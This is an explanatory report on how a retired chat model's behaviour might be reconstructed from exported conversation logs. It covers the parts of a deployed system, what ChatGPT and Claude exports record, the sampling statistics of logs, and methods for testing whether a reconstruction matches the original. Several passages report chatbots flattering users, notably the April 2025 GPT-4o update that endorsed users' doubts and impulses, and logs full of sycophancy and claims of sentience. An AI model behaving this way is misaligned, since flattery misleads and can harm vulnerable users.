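# Reconstructing a discontinued AI model's behaviour from saved conversation logs

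## What a deployed chat model consists of and what retirement takes away

A chat model is a computer program that writes replies to a person's messages. Companies withdraw old models as they release new ones, but users often still have their conversations with the old ones. Reconstructing a discontinued model's behaviour means using those saved conversations (logs, or transcripts) to make another model answer as the old one did. People do this by pasting old chats into a new model, condensing them into notes, or training a new model on thousands of them. They include users who miss a companion or a writing partner and researchers who need to repeat an experiment. Their chances of success depend on where the old behaviour came from.

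### How a reply comes about

Almost every current chat model is a large language model. Its core is a very large set of numbers, the weights, which the developer adjusts during training and which then stay fixed while people use the model. The model reads a stretch of text, the context: the conversation so far, together with any instructions and notes that the operator has placed in front of it. From this context the weights produce a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and starts again until the reply is complete. For a context c and a reply made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

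p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The weights therefore determine a probability distribution over possible replies to any context, including contexts nobody has typed yet. Each reply the user sees is one sample from that distribution, so the same message sent twice to an unchanged model can produce two different answers.

Sampling settings control how the program draws the next word. The best known is temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before converting them to probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60% at temperature 1, "maybe" 30% and "no" 10%, then at temperature 0.5 the probabilities are roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. Close to zero, the program picks "yes" almost every time. Two other settings, top-p and top-k, exclude the least likely words. All three settings are separate from the weights and can be removed separately. *Model deprecations*,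 the list of retirements kept by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, records all three as removed from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. A researcher who noted the temperature used with an old Claude model therefore cannot set it on the newest ones.

The character of a chat model's replies comes largely from the later stages of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a large body of it, and trains it further on example replies written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, the company scores them using a mix of reward signals (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), and an update to the weights makes high-scoring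 replies more likely. The choice and balance of these signals shape the model's replies, but the signals themselves never appear in a conversation. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, such as flattering a user who is plainly wrong, and training encodes it in the weights.

### The rest of the system

The operator builds a product around the weights. Part of it is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, which can set tone, length and rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 a change to the system prompt alone made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, more conversational. Small edits can have unexpected effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of a decline in its coding tool's quality to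 one added instruction, which capped the text between steps at 25 words and final answers at 100 unless the task needed more. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

The same episode had two further causes outside the weights. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Then a bug deleted earlier reasoning from the context on every turn of any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, and users found the model forgetful and repetitive. Many believed the model had got worse, but the API, which served the same models without the surrounding product, was unaffected.

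A router decides which model answers each message. OpenAI's notes describe a router that sent conversations showing acute distress to a different model from the one the user had picked. They also describe a smaller model that takes over when a paying user reaches a usage limit. One conversation can therefore contain replies from several sets of weights. Safety filters are separate programs that inspect a message or a draft reply and may block it. Tools let the model search the web, open files or run code, and their results enter the context as text. A memory store keeps notes about the user and adds some of them to later conversations. These notes can affect how the model behaves as well as which facts it has. OpenAI saw cases in which user memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

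Both the weights and the surrounding text shape a chat model's behaviour, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, showed. The retrained version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. On the Sunday night after the release, the company changed the system prompt, which by its account removed much of the harm quickly. It still went back to the earlier version the next day rather than rely on written instructions to restore the old behaviour. The model's displayed name stayed the same throughout, as it had through five major updates in its first year.

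### Model, external state and protocol

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that helps keep these parts separate. It describes an agent as a triple, A = (M, S, P), with S written as Σ in the paper. M is the model. S is the external state, meaning everything about the assistant that the operator stores as text outside the weights, such as a persona description, standing rules and memories. P is the interaction protocol, meaning the task, the prompt format and the framing of the situation. Sampling settings, tools and filters fit most naturally under P, because they are conditions under which the model runs. A system prompt can belong to S, P or both, since it may contain a persona, a task description or both. A router is harder to fit into this notation because it changes M from one message to the next.

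Replacing a model turns (M, S, P) into (M′, S, P). The operator loads the same files onto a new model and expects the same assistant. Kang and colleagues tested that expectation with three models whose weights anyone can download (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). They gave each model the same persona, a rule-abiding office assistant, and the same three memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from regulated industries five times, with a follow-up message that challenged its first decision. Gemma's final choice was compliant in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek's in 94.5% and GLM's in 93.8%. Reloading the same model moved its score by less than one point. Swapping Gemma with either of the other models changed the score by more than this run-to-run variation, but swapping GLM with DeepSeek did not.

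The gaps are small, and one is barely statistically significant, with no correction for multiple comparisons. A second result from the same experiment matters more for anyone who hopes to transfer a character by moving its files. Removing the same persona and memories from each model lowered Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed that of the other two.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the lasting agent as its identity record, memory and software, and treat the language model as a replaceable part. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its identity, memories and task history intact, so by their definition the agent survived. They don't claim that it behaved the same afterwards, and they consider a transcript raw evidence from which someone must still select what becomes memory.

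Philosophers disagree about what a user of a chat model is talking to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, the interlocutor might survive a change of model partway through a chat. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues instead that each model running in the conversation counts as a separate individual. Neither position predicts whether the replies will change when the model does, so that has to be measured.

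### The stages of retirement

"Retirement" means the end of access to a model through a product or a programming interface. It usually happens in steps, which companies name inconsistently.

Deprecating a model means announcing that it will be shut down. In OpenAI's schedule for developers, a deprecated model still works until its announced shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks' for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

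A company can remove a model from its app long before removing it from the programming interface (API) that other software uses to send it requests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, with a shutdown there set for January 2027. Confusingly, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also calls the removal from ChatGPT a deprecation. The same help page says that existing chats continue on newer models. A user who opens an old conversation therefore sees the original text unchanged, but the next reply comes from different weights (M′ instead of M).

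Removal from the API is harsher for anyone who has built on the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that programmers can keep using an old version of a software library indefinitely, whereas every request to a commercial model fails from its shutdown date. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers paid to train further on a smaller set of their own examples. Some models can still be used after retirement. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that Amazon's cloud service sets its own end dates for other companies' models, so a model may remain available there after its maker has retired it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes a model that is formally retired but still open to paying subscribers. Anthropic says it cannot do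 this for every model because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's definition of a retired model includes deleting the weights, which would be the final step. Caswell (2026) writes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that developers almost never take this step, and Anthropic has promised to preserve weights long term. Stored weights are no use to an outsider who cannot run them, but the developer can reverse the retirement only as long as they exist.

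### Who still holds what

The table sets out the usual position after a closed commercial model has gone from both app and API.

| Part | User of the app | Outside researcher | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Own chats, if exported or still in the account | Prompts and outputs saved at the time | Whatever its retention rules leave |
| Persona text, custom instructions, memories | Usually visible and open to copying | Whatever the researcher wrote for the study | Yes, while the account lasts |
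| The product's system prompt | Rarely | Rarely; the study's own prompt, yes | Yes, if archived |
| Sampling settings, tools, filters, router | No | Only the settings chosen and noted down | Yes, if archived |
| Weights | No | No | Yes, unless deleted |

For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired by the date of publication or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement. The count may understate the problem because it covers only abstracts and leaves out unannounced changes to models that are nominally still in service. Open-weight models, about 12% of the mentions, have no retirement date, but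 Wolfrath and colleagues point out that repeating a study with one also requires the original prompt, temperature and output format.

The loss can happen within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a researchers' audit of their own earlier work, which queried fifteen named models in May and June 2026. It reports that ten of them had gone by 17 August. The raw outputs survive, so anyone can check what those ten models answered. But a new question sent to any of them through the same service returns only a retirement notice, and a new answer would have to come from a copy running elsewhere, if one exists.

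### Three things to restore

People who want a model "back" may want quite different things, as an invented example shows. Ines has spent a year talking to a chat model about a quarrel with her brother. One evening she writes that she has finished the fourth draft of her letter to him and asks whether to send it that night. The model replies: "Fourth draft, same brother. Sleep on it, then post it before you can start a fifth."

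The first target is the record, which is the exact text of those two messages and their date. Ines has it as soon as she saves the file, and she can read it without a model.

The next two components are the remembered facts and the manner of the replies. The facts here are that there is a brother, a quarrel and a letter in its fourth draft, and the manner is brief and dry, with some teasing and one piece of practical advice. Both can be written down, and a new model that reads the description can begin its next reply in the same voice.

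The third target is the model's dispositions. Suppose Ines writes a month later that her brother has answered coldly, that she plans to cut him off for good, and that she wants to be told she is right. The old model might have agreed, asked what the letter said, or told her to wait. Its weights, together with the external state and protocol of that day, gave each of those replies some probability. The saved exchange offers a hint, since the model once advised her to sleep on a decision, but one remark about a letter is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a demand for approval. A new model could have all the information about the brother and match the old model's dry tone perfectly, yet encourage her where the old one would have held back.

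Asking the new model about its principles would not reveal the difference. Before each dilemma, Kang and colleagues asked their three models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every answer scored at least four out of five for commitment to the rules, but the models still broke them at rates between 2.9% and 6.2%.

In this report, the source model is the discontinued model and the recipient model is its intended replacement. The question is which of the three targets a recipient can reach with each of the following: the log alone, the log plus the surviving external state, further training on the log, or the source model's own weights.

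## What a conversation log records and what it leaves out

For most users, the log is a file that the provider sends on request. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a compressed folder that holds the conversations in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, as well as other account data and a viewer. The folder can take seven days to arrive, and people on Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot request it themselves. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes a similar download that includes conversations and account details but not the original files a user uploaded.

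Neither company's help page lists the individual fields, so the details come from developers who have documented the contents of real exports. Both companies can change the format without notice.

### Inside the file

*Data Models*, the documentation for a program that converts ChatGPT exports, lists a title, a creation time, a default model and a set of nodes for each conversation. Each node holds at most one message and identifies its parent and children. If Ines had been using ChatGPT, her message about the fourth draft would be in one node and the model's reply in the next. The reply's node would contain the author's role ("assistant"), the text, the time in seconds since the start of 1970, a weight of 1 for a visible message or 0 for a hidden one, and metadata. A real node posted to OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*,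 has metadata that lists both the model for that message ("gpt-4o") and the conversation's default model.

The nodes form a tree because a ChatGPT conversation can branch. A regenerated reply becomes a sibling of the old one, and editing an earlier message starts a new branch there. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. To turn these trees into readable transcripts, they followed the current branch back to its beginning and dropped the hidden nodes, which they note can still influence the visible reply. Anyone who copies a chat from the screen also leaves out the other branches and the hidden nodes, usually without knowing it.

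Claude's export is simpler. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, which was checked in February 2026 against a real export of 90 conversations, describes a single sequence of messages, each with its sender, text and times. Some messages also contain blocks for the model's reasoning and tool use. Separate files hold projects and memories.

| Item | ChatGPT export | Claude export |
|---|---|---|
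| Messages and times | Yes | Yes |
| Regenerated and edited versions | Yes, as branches | No branches observed |
| Model that wrote each reply | Usually | No field observed |
| The user's own instructions | Yes, as a message type | Project instructions |
| Memories | Saved ones traceable through tool messages | Yes, as blocks of text |
| Visible reasoning | Text and summaries for some models | Text and summaries |
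| Sampling settings | None listed | None listed |
| Probabilities of other replies | None listed | None listed |

The ChatGPT format has a message role for system-generated context, but *Data Models* does not list the product's full system prompt as a field. The Claude field list has no place for a system prompt.

### Text the model read and the user did not

Memory is one input whose absence from a log can matter a lot. ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory. The older kind consists of short saved notes, which can be traced through an export. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered 2,050 of these notes from exports donated by 80 users, by following the messages of an internal tool named "bio". ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without an explicit request. A user's export may therefore list facts that shaped the replies but that the user never chose to store.

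The newer kind of chat memory is harder to trace. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. The product apparently kept a running summary of his past chats and inserted it at the start of each new one. He saw the summary only by prompting the model to print it. If he hadn't asked about the sign, the saved conversation would not explain it, and a later reader might conclude that the model tended to add place names to pictures.

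Claude's export includes its memory text, but Portable AI Memory describes it as one undated block for conversations and one for each project, so the export doesn't show what a block contained on the day of an old reply.

Logs may also lack a model's full reasoning, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer and that guides the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the visible "thinking" text is always a summary and that the full version is sent encrypted. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* reports that session logs from Anthropic's coding tool contained a 600-character encrypted signature with no readable text. ChatGPT exports can contain "thoughts" with a summary beside them, though OpenAI's export page does not explain how complete they are. Missing reasoning matters to anyone hoping to pass on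 a model's habits, because Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that removing the reasoning from a history weakened the transfer of those habits to another model.

A conversation log contains the model's reply but only part of the context the model read. Someone who gives that part to a new model and gets a different answer cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the new model's weights and how much from the missing text.

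### Who wrote each reply

A ChatGPT export usually labels each reply with a model, though Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* says the field may be missing. Neither Portable AI Memory's guide to Claude nor LLM Conversations Viewer's *Supported Formats* lists a model field for Claude's chat export. A user who spoke to three Claude models over a year can tell them apart only by the dates and their own memory. Anthropic's coding tool is an exception. According to yurukusa, who publishes an independent guide to checking its logs, the files on the user's computer name the model served for every reply.

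Model labels can also disappear later. A customer of the search company Kagi reports in *After migration assistant metadata eg model name is lost* that a chat from February 2025 had an empty model field when exported in June 2026, after the company had moved to a new version of its assistant. Saving a chat as a document also removes the labels. Of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the eight that arrived as PDF or Word files had none.

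The other eleven users' logs each contain messages from more than one model. Each user's most frequent model accounted for between 67% and 96% of the labelled messages. Much of this mixing is ordinary, because people choose to change models and providers replace the default. Some of it happens without the user doing anything. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI's safety router worked message by message and could temporarily switch models mid-chat when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

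Some messages are more likely to trigger a switch than others. The Decoder described a technical review in which even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the model's own persona. These exchanges matter most to someone trying to recover a companion. If the transcript is unlabelled, a user could mistake the stricter model's replies for the old model's way of handling grief, and a new model trained on them would learn to imitate the wrong model. The switches also affected later replies, because the other model's message stayed in the conversation and the original model continued from it.

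Even a correct label may not identify the exact version of a model. GPT-4o, for example, changed several times under one name. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI offered the later ChatGPT version to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest", removed it in February 2026 and never published a dated copy. The last fixed version dates from November 2024. A message labelled "gpt-4o" from the summer of 2025 therefore comes from a version that outsiders can no longer use. The date of each message is as useful as the label because readers can use it to match replies to announced updates.

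### One reply from each distribution

Even a log that included every hidden input and attributed every line to the right author would be only a sample of the model's behaviour. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y in context x, the log usually contains one y for each x and no record of p.

When Ines asked whether to send her letter that night, the model told her to sleep on it. Her file would contain the same sentence whether the model had a 95% chance of giving some version of that advice or only a 40% chance, and would usually have told her to go ahead. The advice is about 2.4 times as likely in the first case (0.95 / 0.40), so a person who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should end up about 70% confident in the first. That is a modest gain in confidence about the model's basic attitude to impulsive decisions.

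One logged reply that advises waiting doesn't show how often the model would have given that advice. Sampling more replies to the same message would have shown this. If the model advised waiting 95% of the time, ten fresh replies would all advise it in about 60% of attempts. If it did so 40% of the time, all ten would agree on waiting only about once in 9,500 attempts. But this test needs the old model to be running. Most logs contain several replies to the same message only where a user regenerated one, and users do that mainly when they want something different.

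Similar contexts in a log can partly make up for this. If Ines had asked about twenty hasty decisions over the year and the model had advised delay in nineteen, she could treat them as twenty samples of one tendency. The usual 95% confidence interval for how often the model advises delay would run from about 75% to almost 100%. This estimate depends on the twenty situations being alike in whatever respect the model responded to, and she could not be sure of that from the log.

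### Rare behaviour

Some of the behaviour people most want to know about is rare: an unprompted remark that made a user laugh for a week, or a harmful reply to someone in crisis. Suppose a tendency appears in one conversation in 1,000 and a user has saved 500. The chance that a given conversation does not show it is 0.999. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them does is

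0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So about 61% of users with logs that size would have no example. A user would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of at least one.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a reader searches 500 conversations and finds no instance, the highest plausible rate r is, by convention, the rate at which an empty search would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. This upper bound is six times the true rate in the example. Finding a single instance would not help much either, because the 95% interval would then stretch from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

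One person's log can easily miss rare behaviour, because most people have fewer than 500 conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, an average of 162 each. If a behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, a person with 162 conversations has an 85% chance of never seeing it, while the full collection would be expected to contain about 200 examples.

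The independence assumption usually makes these figures too optimistic. A tendency may appear only in certain situations, and 500 conversations about recipes contain no information about how a model answers a suicidal user. Moore and colleagues validated just 69 user messages expressing suicidal thoughts among the 391,562 messages in their logs, although they had selected people whose chats had gone badly wrong. They also found that chatbots described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067, so counting conversations can hide how rarely the conditions for a behaviour occur in a log.

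### Why different models can fit the same log

More data would reduce these sampling errors. A different problem would remain even if every estimate were exact.

Call the logged contexts x₁ to xₙ and the replies y₁ to yₙ. The standard measure of how well a model p fits the log is the probability it gives to what was actually written:

L(p) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ).

A second model, q, could give the same probabilities as p for every logged context but behave differently elsewhere. Then L(q) = L(p), so the log gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Statisticians say that the data fail to identify the model. For example, p might tell Ines to wait before cutting off her brother, while q might congratulate her on her courage. If she never raised the subject, both models fit her year of conversations equally well.

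Two models can fit a log equally well and still differ, even in contexts the log contains. The fit depends only on the replies that were logged, so the models can divide the remaining probability differently among other replies. In a reconstruction, the recipient model's training, its habits and any instructions its new operator has added determine whatever the log leaves open.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October 2025 to ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve how it responded to people in distress. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Someone who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets throughout that autumn would probably have a log with little sign of the change. The versions before and after the update would fit that log almost equally well, even though they would respond differently to a message from someone in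 distress.

An obvious objection is that this argument would rule out predicting anything from any record, since almost every real conversation is new in some detail. Yet people predict one another from past behaviour all the time. Model q is also unlike real models, which do not have a separate setting for each context. The same weights produce every reply, and training that rewards flattery about poems is likely to produce flattery about business plans too. If dispositions come in groups, observing a few may reveal many others.

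In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, across subjects as different as physics and romance. Claims of sentience tended to occur close to declarations of affection. This evidence is limited because the 19 users were not typical and may have steered their chatbots towards both sentience claims and affection at once. Still, a reader of such a log would be right to expect flattery on a new topic.

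The reply defeats the extreme version of the argument, but there is still a limit to what a log can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chat models that urge caution over angry letters also urge caution over family estrangement 80% of the time, while other models do so 30% of the time. A long log can convince Ines that her old model belonged to the first group. Her forecast that it would urge caution over estrangement then rises to 80%, and a thousand more conversations about letters will not raise it further. Only a conversation about estrangement, or something closely related, would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

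The correlation between text and behaviour also has to hold in the new model. Someone may correctly infer from the log that the old model was cautious, but the new model may act differently when given that description. Kang and colleagues' experiment with the rule-abiding office assistant gives a reason to expect this, because removing the same persona and memories lowered one model's compliance but hardly affected that of two others. Training the new model on the log gives it more information than a description would, and can sometimes pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. The result still depends on the new model, so the log is not sufficient by itself.

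Dispositions that apply across many situations are the easiest to infer from a log. A habit of dry humour appears throughout the log, but a boundary that the developer trained for one dangerous subject may not show in conversations about anything else, and may even conflict with the model's general manner.

### Which conversations survive

A log is also a selective sample. One user created nearly all of its contexts, which reflect that user's subjects, language and patience. The model's replies depended on those contexts and, where memory was on, on a profile of the user, so two people with accurate logs of the same model can describe different characters. For example, the model's replies in Ines's file may be brisk because she writes briskly.

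When users regenerate replies they dislike, the conversation they keep understates how often the model gave such replies. Suppose a model begins half its replies to a certain kind of message with a lecture, and the user asks for one new reply whenever this happens. Half of the new replies also begin with a lecture, so the rate in the kept conversation falls from 50% to 25%. A new model trained on that conversation would reflect the user's preferences as well as the original model's tendencies. A full ChatGPT export includes the rejected replies, so this bias can be corrected, but a copied transcript contains only the replies the user kept.

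OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats, and amitkoth's guide to exporting Claude projects quotes a similar exclusion from Anthropic's Privacy Center. People may delete the conversations that embarrassed or upset them, which would make the model look steadier in the surviving logs than it was.

Migration tools can remove still more. In *ChatGPT Me*, alyssafuward describes an export of more than 1,000 conversations that took up about 131 megabytes. Her tool kept only the titles and her own messages, about 3% of the total. That suited her purpose of teaching Claude about herself, but it removed the model's replies, which someone reconstructing the old model's behaviour would need.

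A provider's logs would remove some of these biases. They cover many users, so they include situations that no single person encounters. Many people also send nearly the same request, so the logs contain something close to repeated samples from one context. If its retention rules allow, the provider may also have the system prompt, the retrieved memories, the sampling settings and the router's choice for each message. It could then tell authors apart and compare versions much more reliably than a user can.

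Pooled logs lose details that matter to anyone who wants a particular relationship back. Automatic tools removed names, places and phone numbers from the 202,590 donated conversations. Such a collection can show how often a model advised people to wait, but it no longer names Ines's brother. It also still contains only answers to questions that people happened to ask. Thousands of other users' conversations about family quarrels would improve a prediction of what the old model would have told Ines about cutting him off, but they wouldn't show what it would have written after a year of her letters.

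## How to test whether old behaviour has been restored

Suppose Ines gives her year of conversations to a new model and sends it the message about the fourth draft again, and it tells her to post the letter that night. The old model might have given the same answer on a second attempt, so the reconstruction hasn't necessarily failed just because this answer differs from the logged reply. To judge a candidate (a recipient model that someone has adapted using the log), testers first need to know how consistently the original answered the same message.

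### The original against itself

If the old model advised waiting 80% of the time and sending 20% of the time, two separate runs would agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A model's self-agreement on a question is the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible answers, so a perfect copy would agree with the original only 68% of the time here.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the hardware carries out its sums. Rounding then makes the scores differ slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the reply follows from that token. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same models twice on web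 programming tasks at temperature zero, and 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail for one model and 12.7% for another.

Testers have to measure variation between runs for each model, because some models vary much more than others. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), some models returned identical text in 40 repeats, while others varied. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran every model three times in each condition and found that the standard deviation between runs, σ, ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 percentage points. It treats two single runs as different only if their scores differ by more than about 1.96 × σ × √2. That threshold is about half a percentage point for the steadiest combination of model and condition and almost seven points for the noisiest.

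Without a baseline for run-to-run variation, a change is hard to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, and suggests that the provider had changed something without announcing it. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result.

After shutdown, outsiders cannot measure the original model's self-agreement, and they cannot recover it from a log with one reply per message. Models differ widely, so a figure borrowed from another model would be a guess. Someone who expects a model to be retired can avoid the problem by sending it a set of prompts ten times each and saving every reply with its settings. Those repeats determine which of the following tests are possible.

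| Test | What it needs | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log | Old conversations the candidate has never received | Agreement with the saved replies | One saved reply may be untypical |
| Likelihood | A candidate with readable token probabilities | How probable the old replies are under the candidate | The same advice in other words scores badly |
| Style classifier | Many replies from both models to the same prompts | How easily a program tells them apart | It can miss a change in decisions |
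| Two-sample test | Several replies per prompt from both models | Whether their replies differ by more than chance | It can detect differences too small to matter |
| Recorded battery | Situations and repeated replies saved before retirement | Agreement on each situation | It covers only the situations someone included |
| Blind judgement | People who knew the old model | Whether they can tell the difference | Tone can outweigh substance |

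### Holding back part of the log

The simplest test uses conversations that the candidate model has not seen. Before adapting the candidate, the tester sets aside perhaps a fifth of the log. Setting aside whole conversations is better than setting aside scattered messages, because later messages often repeat earlier ones. The candidate then receives each of these conversations up to the point where the old model replied, and writes its own reply. The tester compares the two replies on a question chosen in advance, such as whether each advises waiting.

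The unadapted recipient should take the same test, since two chat models will often agree anyway. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) shows how much such a baseline matters in a study of people. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 dilemmas, mostly with three to five options. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy after reading the full interviews and 39.2% with no information about the person. Picking the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%.

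Copying can also inflate the result. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models by giving them three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asking for a new review on a different topic. On the paper's measure of writing style, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the reviewers' styles, at 0.300. But with the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the examples, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same people (from half as many comparisons). A candidate that repeats "sleep on it" from Ines's log may have copied the phrase without the old model's caution.

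### Scoring the old replies

In a second test, the tester gives the candidate a held-out context and calculates the probability it assigns to the old model's actual reply, so the candidate doesn't have to generate any text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a tiny number for a long reply, so testers usually average the log probabilities instead.

Small improvements per token multiply over the length of a reply. If adaptation raises the typical probability of each token in a 20-token reply from 0.40 to 0.50, the whole reply becomes about 87 times as likely (1.25²⁰).

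This measure is sensitive, but much of that sensitivity is to wording. A candidate might assign a low probability to "Sleep on it, then post it" because it would normally write "Leave it until morning". The log also does not record the probabilities the old model assigned to its own replies, so the tester can see that the candidate's score has improved but not how close it is to the score the old model would get.

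*DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that partly gets around this. For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the model being tested and typically 100 from a reference model run locally. The tester then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the single reply against the others. If the two models behave identically, every rank should be equally likely over many prompts.

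A rank test would suit an ordinary log because it needs only one old reply per prompt. The candidate would serve as the reference model, and if the old replies' ranks clustered at one end, that would show the replies were unusual for it. But the candidate must receive the same context and use the same sampling settings as the original model, and logs often omit both.

### Telling models apart by their writing

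The third test uses a classifier, a program trained to identify which model wrote a reply. Both models answer the same prompts. The classifier learns from some of the replies and then labels others it has not seen. If the candidate writes exactly like the original, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy should be close to 50%.

Chat models are usually easy to tell apart. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gupta and Ishihara found a similar pattern in newer models, with about 87% accuracy in distinguishing seven sources (six models and human reviewers), compared with 14% for guessing.

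Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 72% for distinguishing Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would give 50%, and 86% for two sizes of Qwen model, 8B and 32B. If a candidate comes from the same family as the original, low classifier accuracy may therefore reflect their shared origins, so the tester should also run the classifier on the unadapted recipient.

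A classifier can be simple. One in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) uses short sequences of words and characters, and 43 features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Formatting alone can identify a model. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with a placeholder, leaving only elements such as headings and bullet points, a classifier still identified the correct model out of five 73.1% of the time. If the old product's system prompt forbade bullet points and the new one allows them, a classifier may separate the two models for that reason alone.

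### Testing whether two sets of replies differ

A two-sample test compares whole sets of replies without training a classifier. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one to check whether a company was really serving the model it advertised. The tester collects about ten replies to each of 20–25 prompts from both models, then measures how similar each pair of replies to the same prompt is. Gao and colleagues' preferred measure counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. The result is a distance:

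average similarity within the original's replies + average similarity within the candidate's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

The distance is about zero if replies from different models are as similar as replies from the same model. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies, shuffle the labels showing which model wrote them, and recalculate the distance many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions give a distance as large as the real one, testers usually conclude that the models differ.

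In Gao and colleagues' experiments, with ten replies per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected a swap to another model every time, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. A normal log is not enough for this test because the first term in the formula measures similarity among the original's replies to the same prompt, which requires at least two replies.

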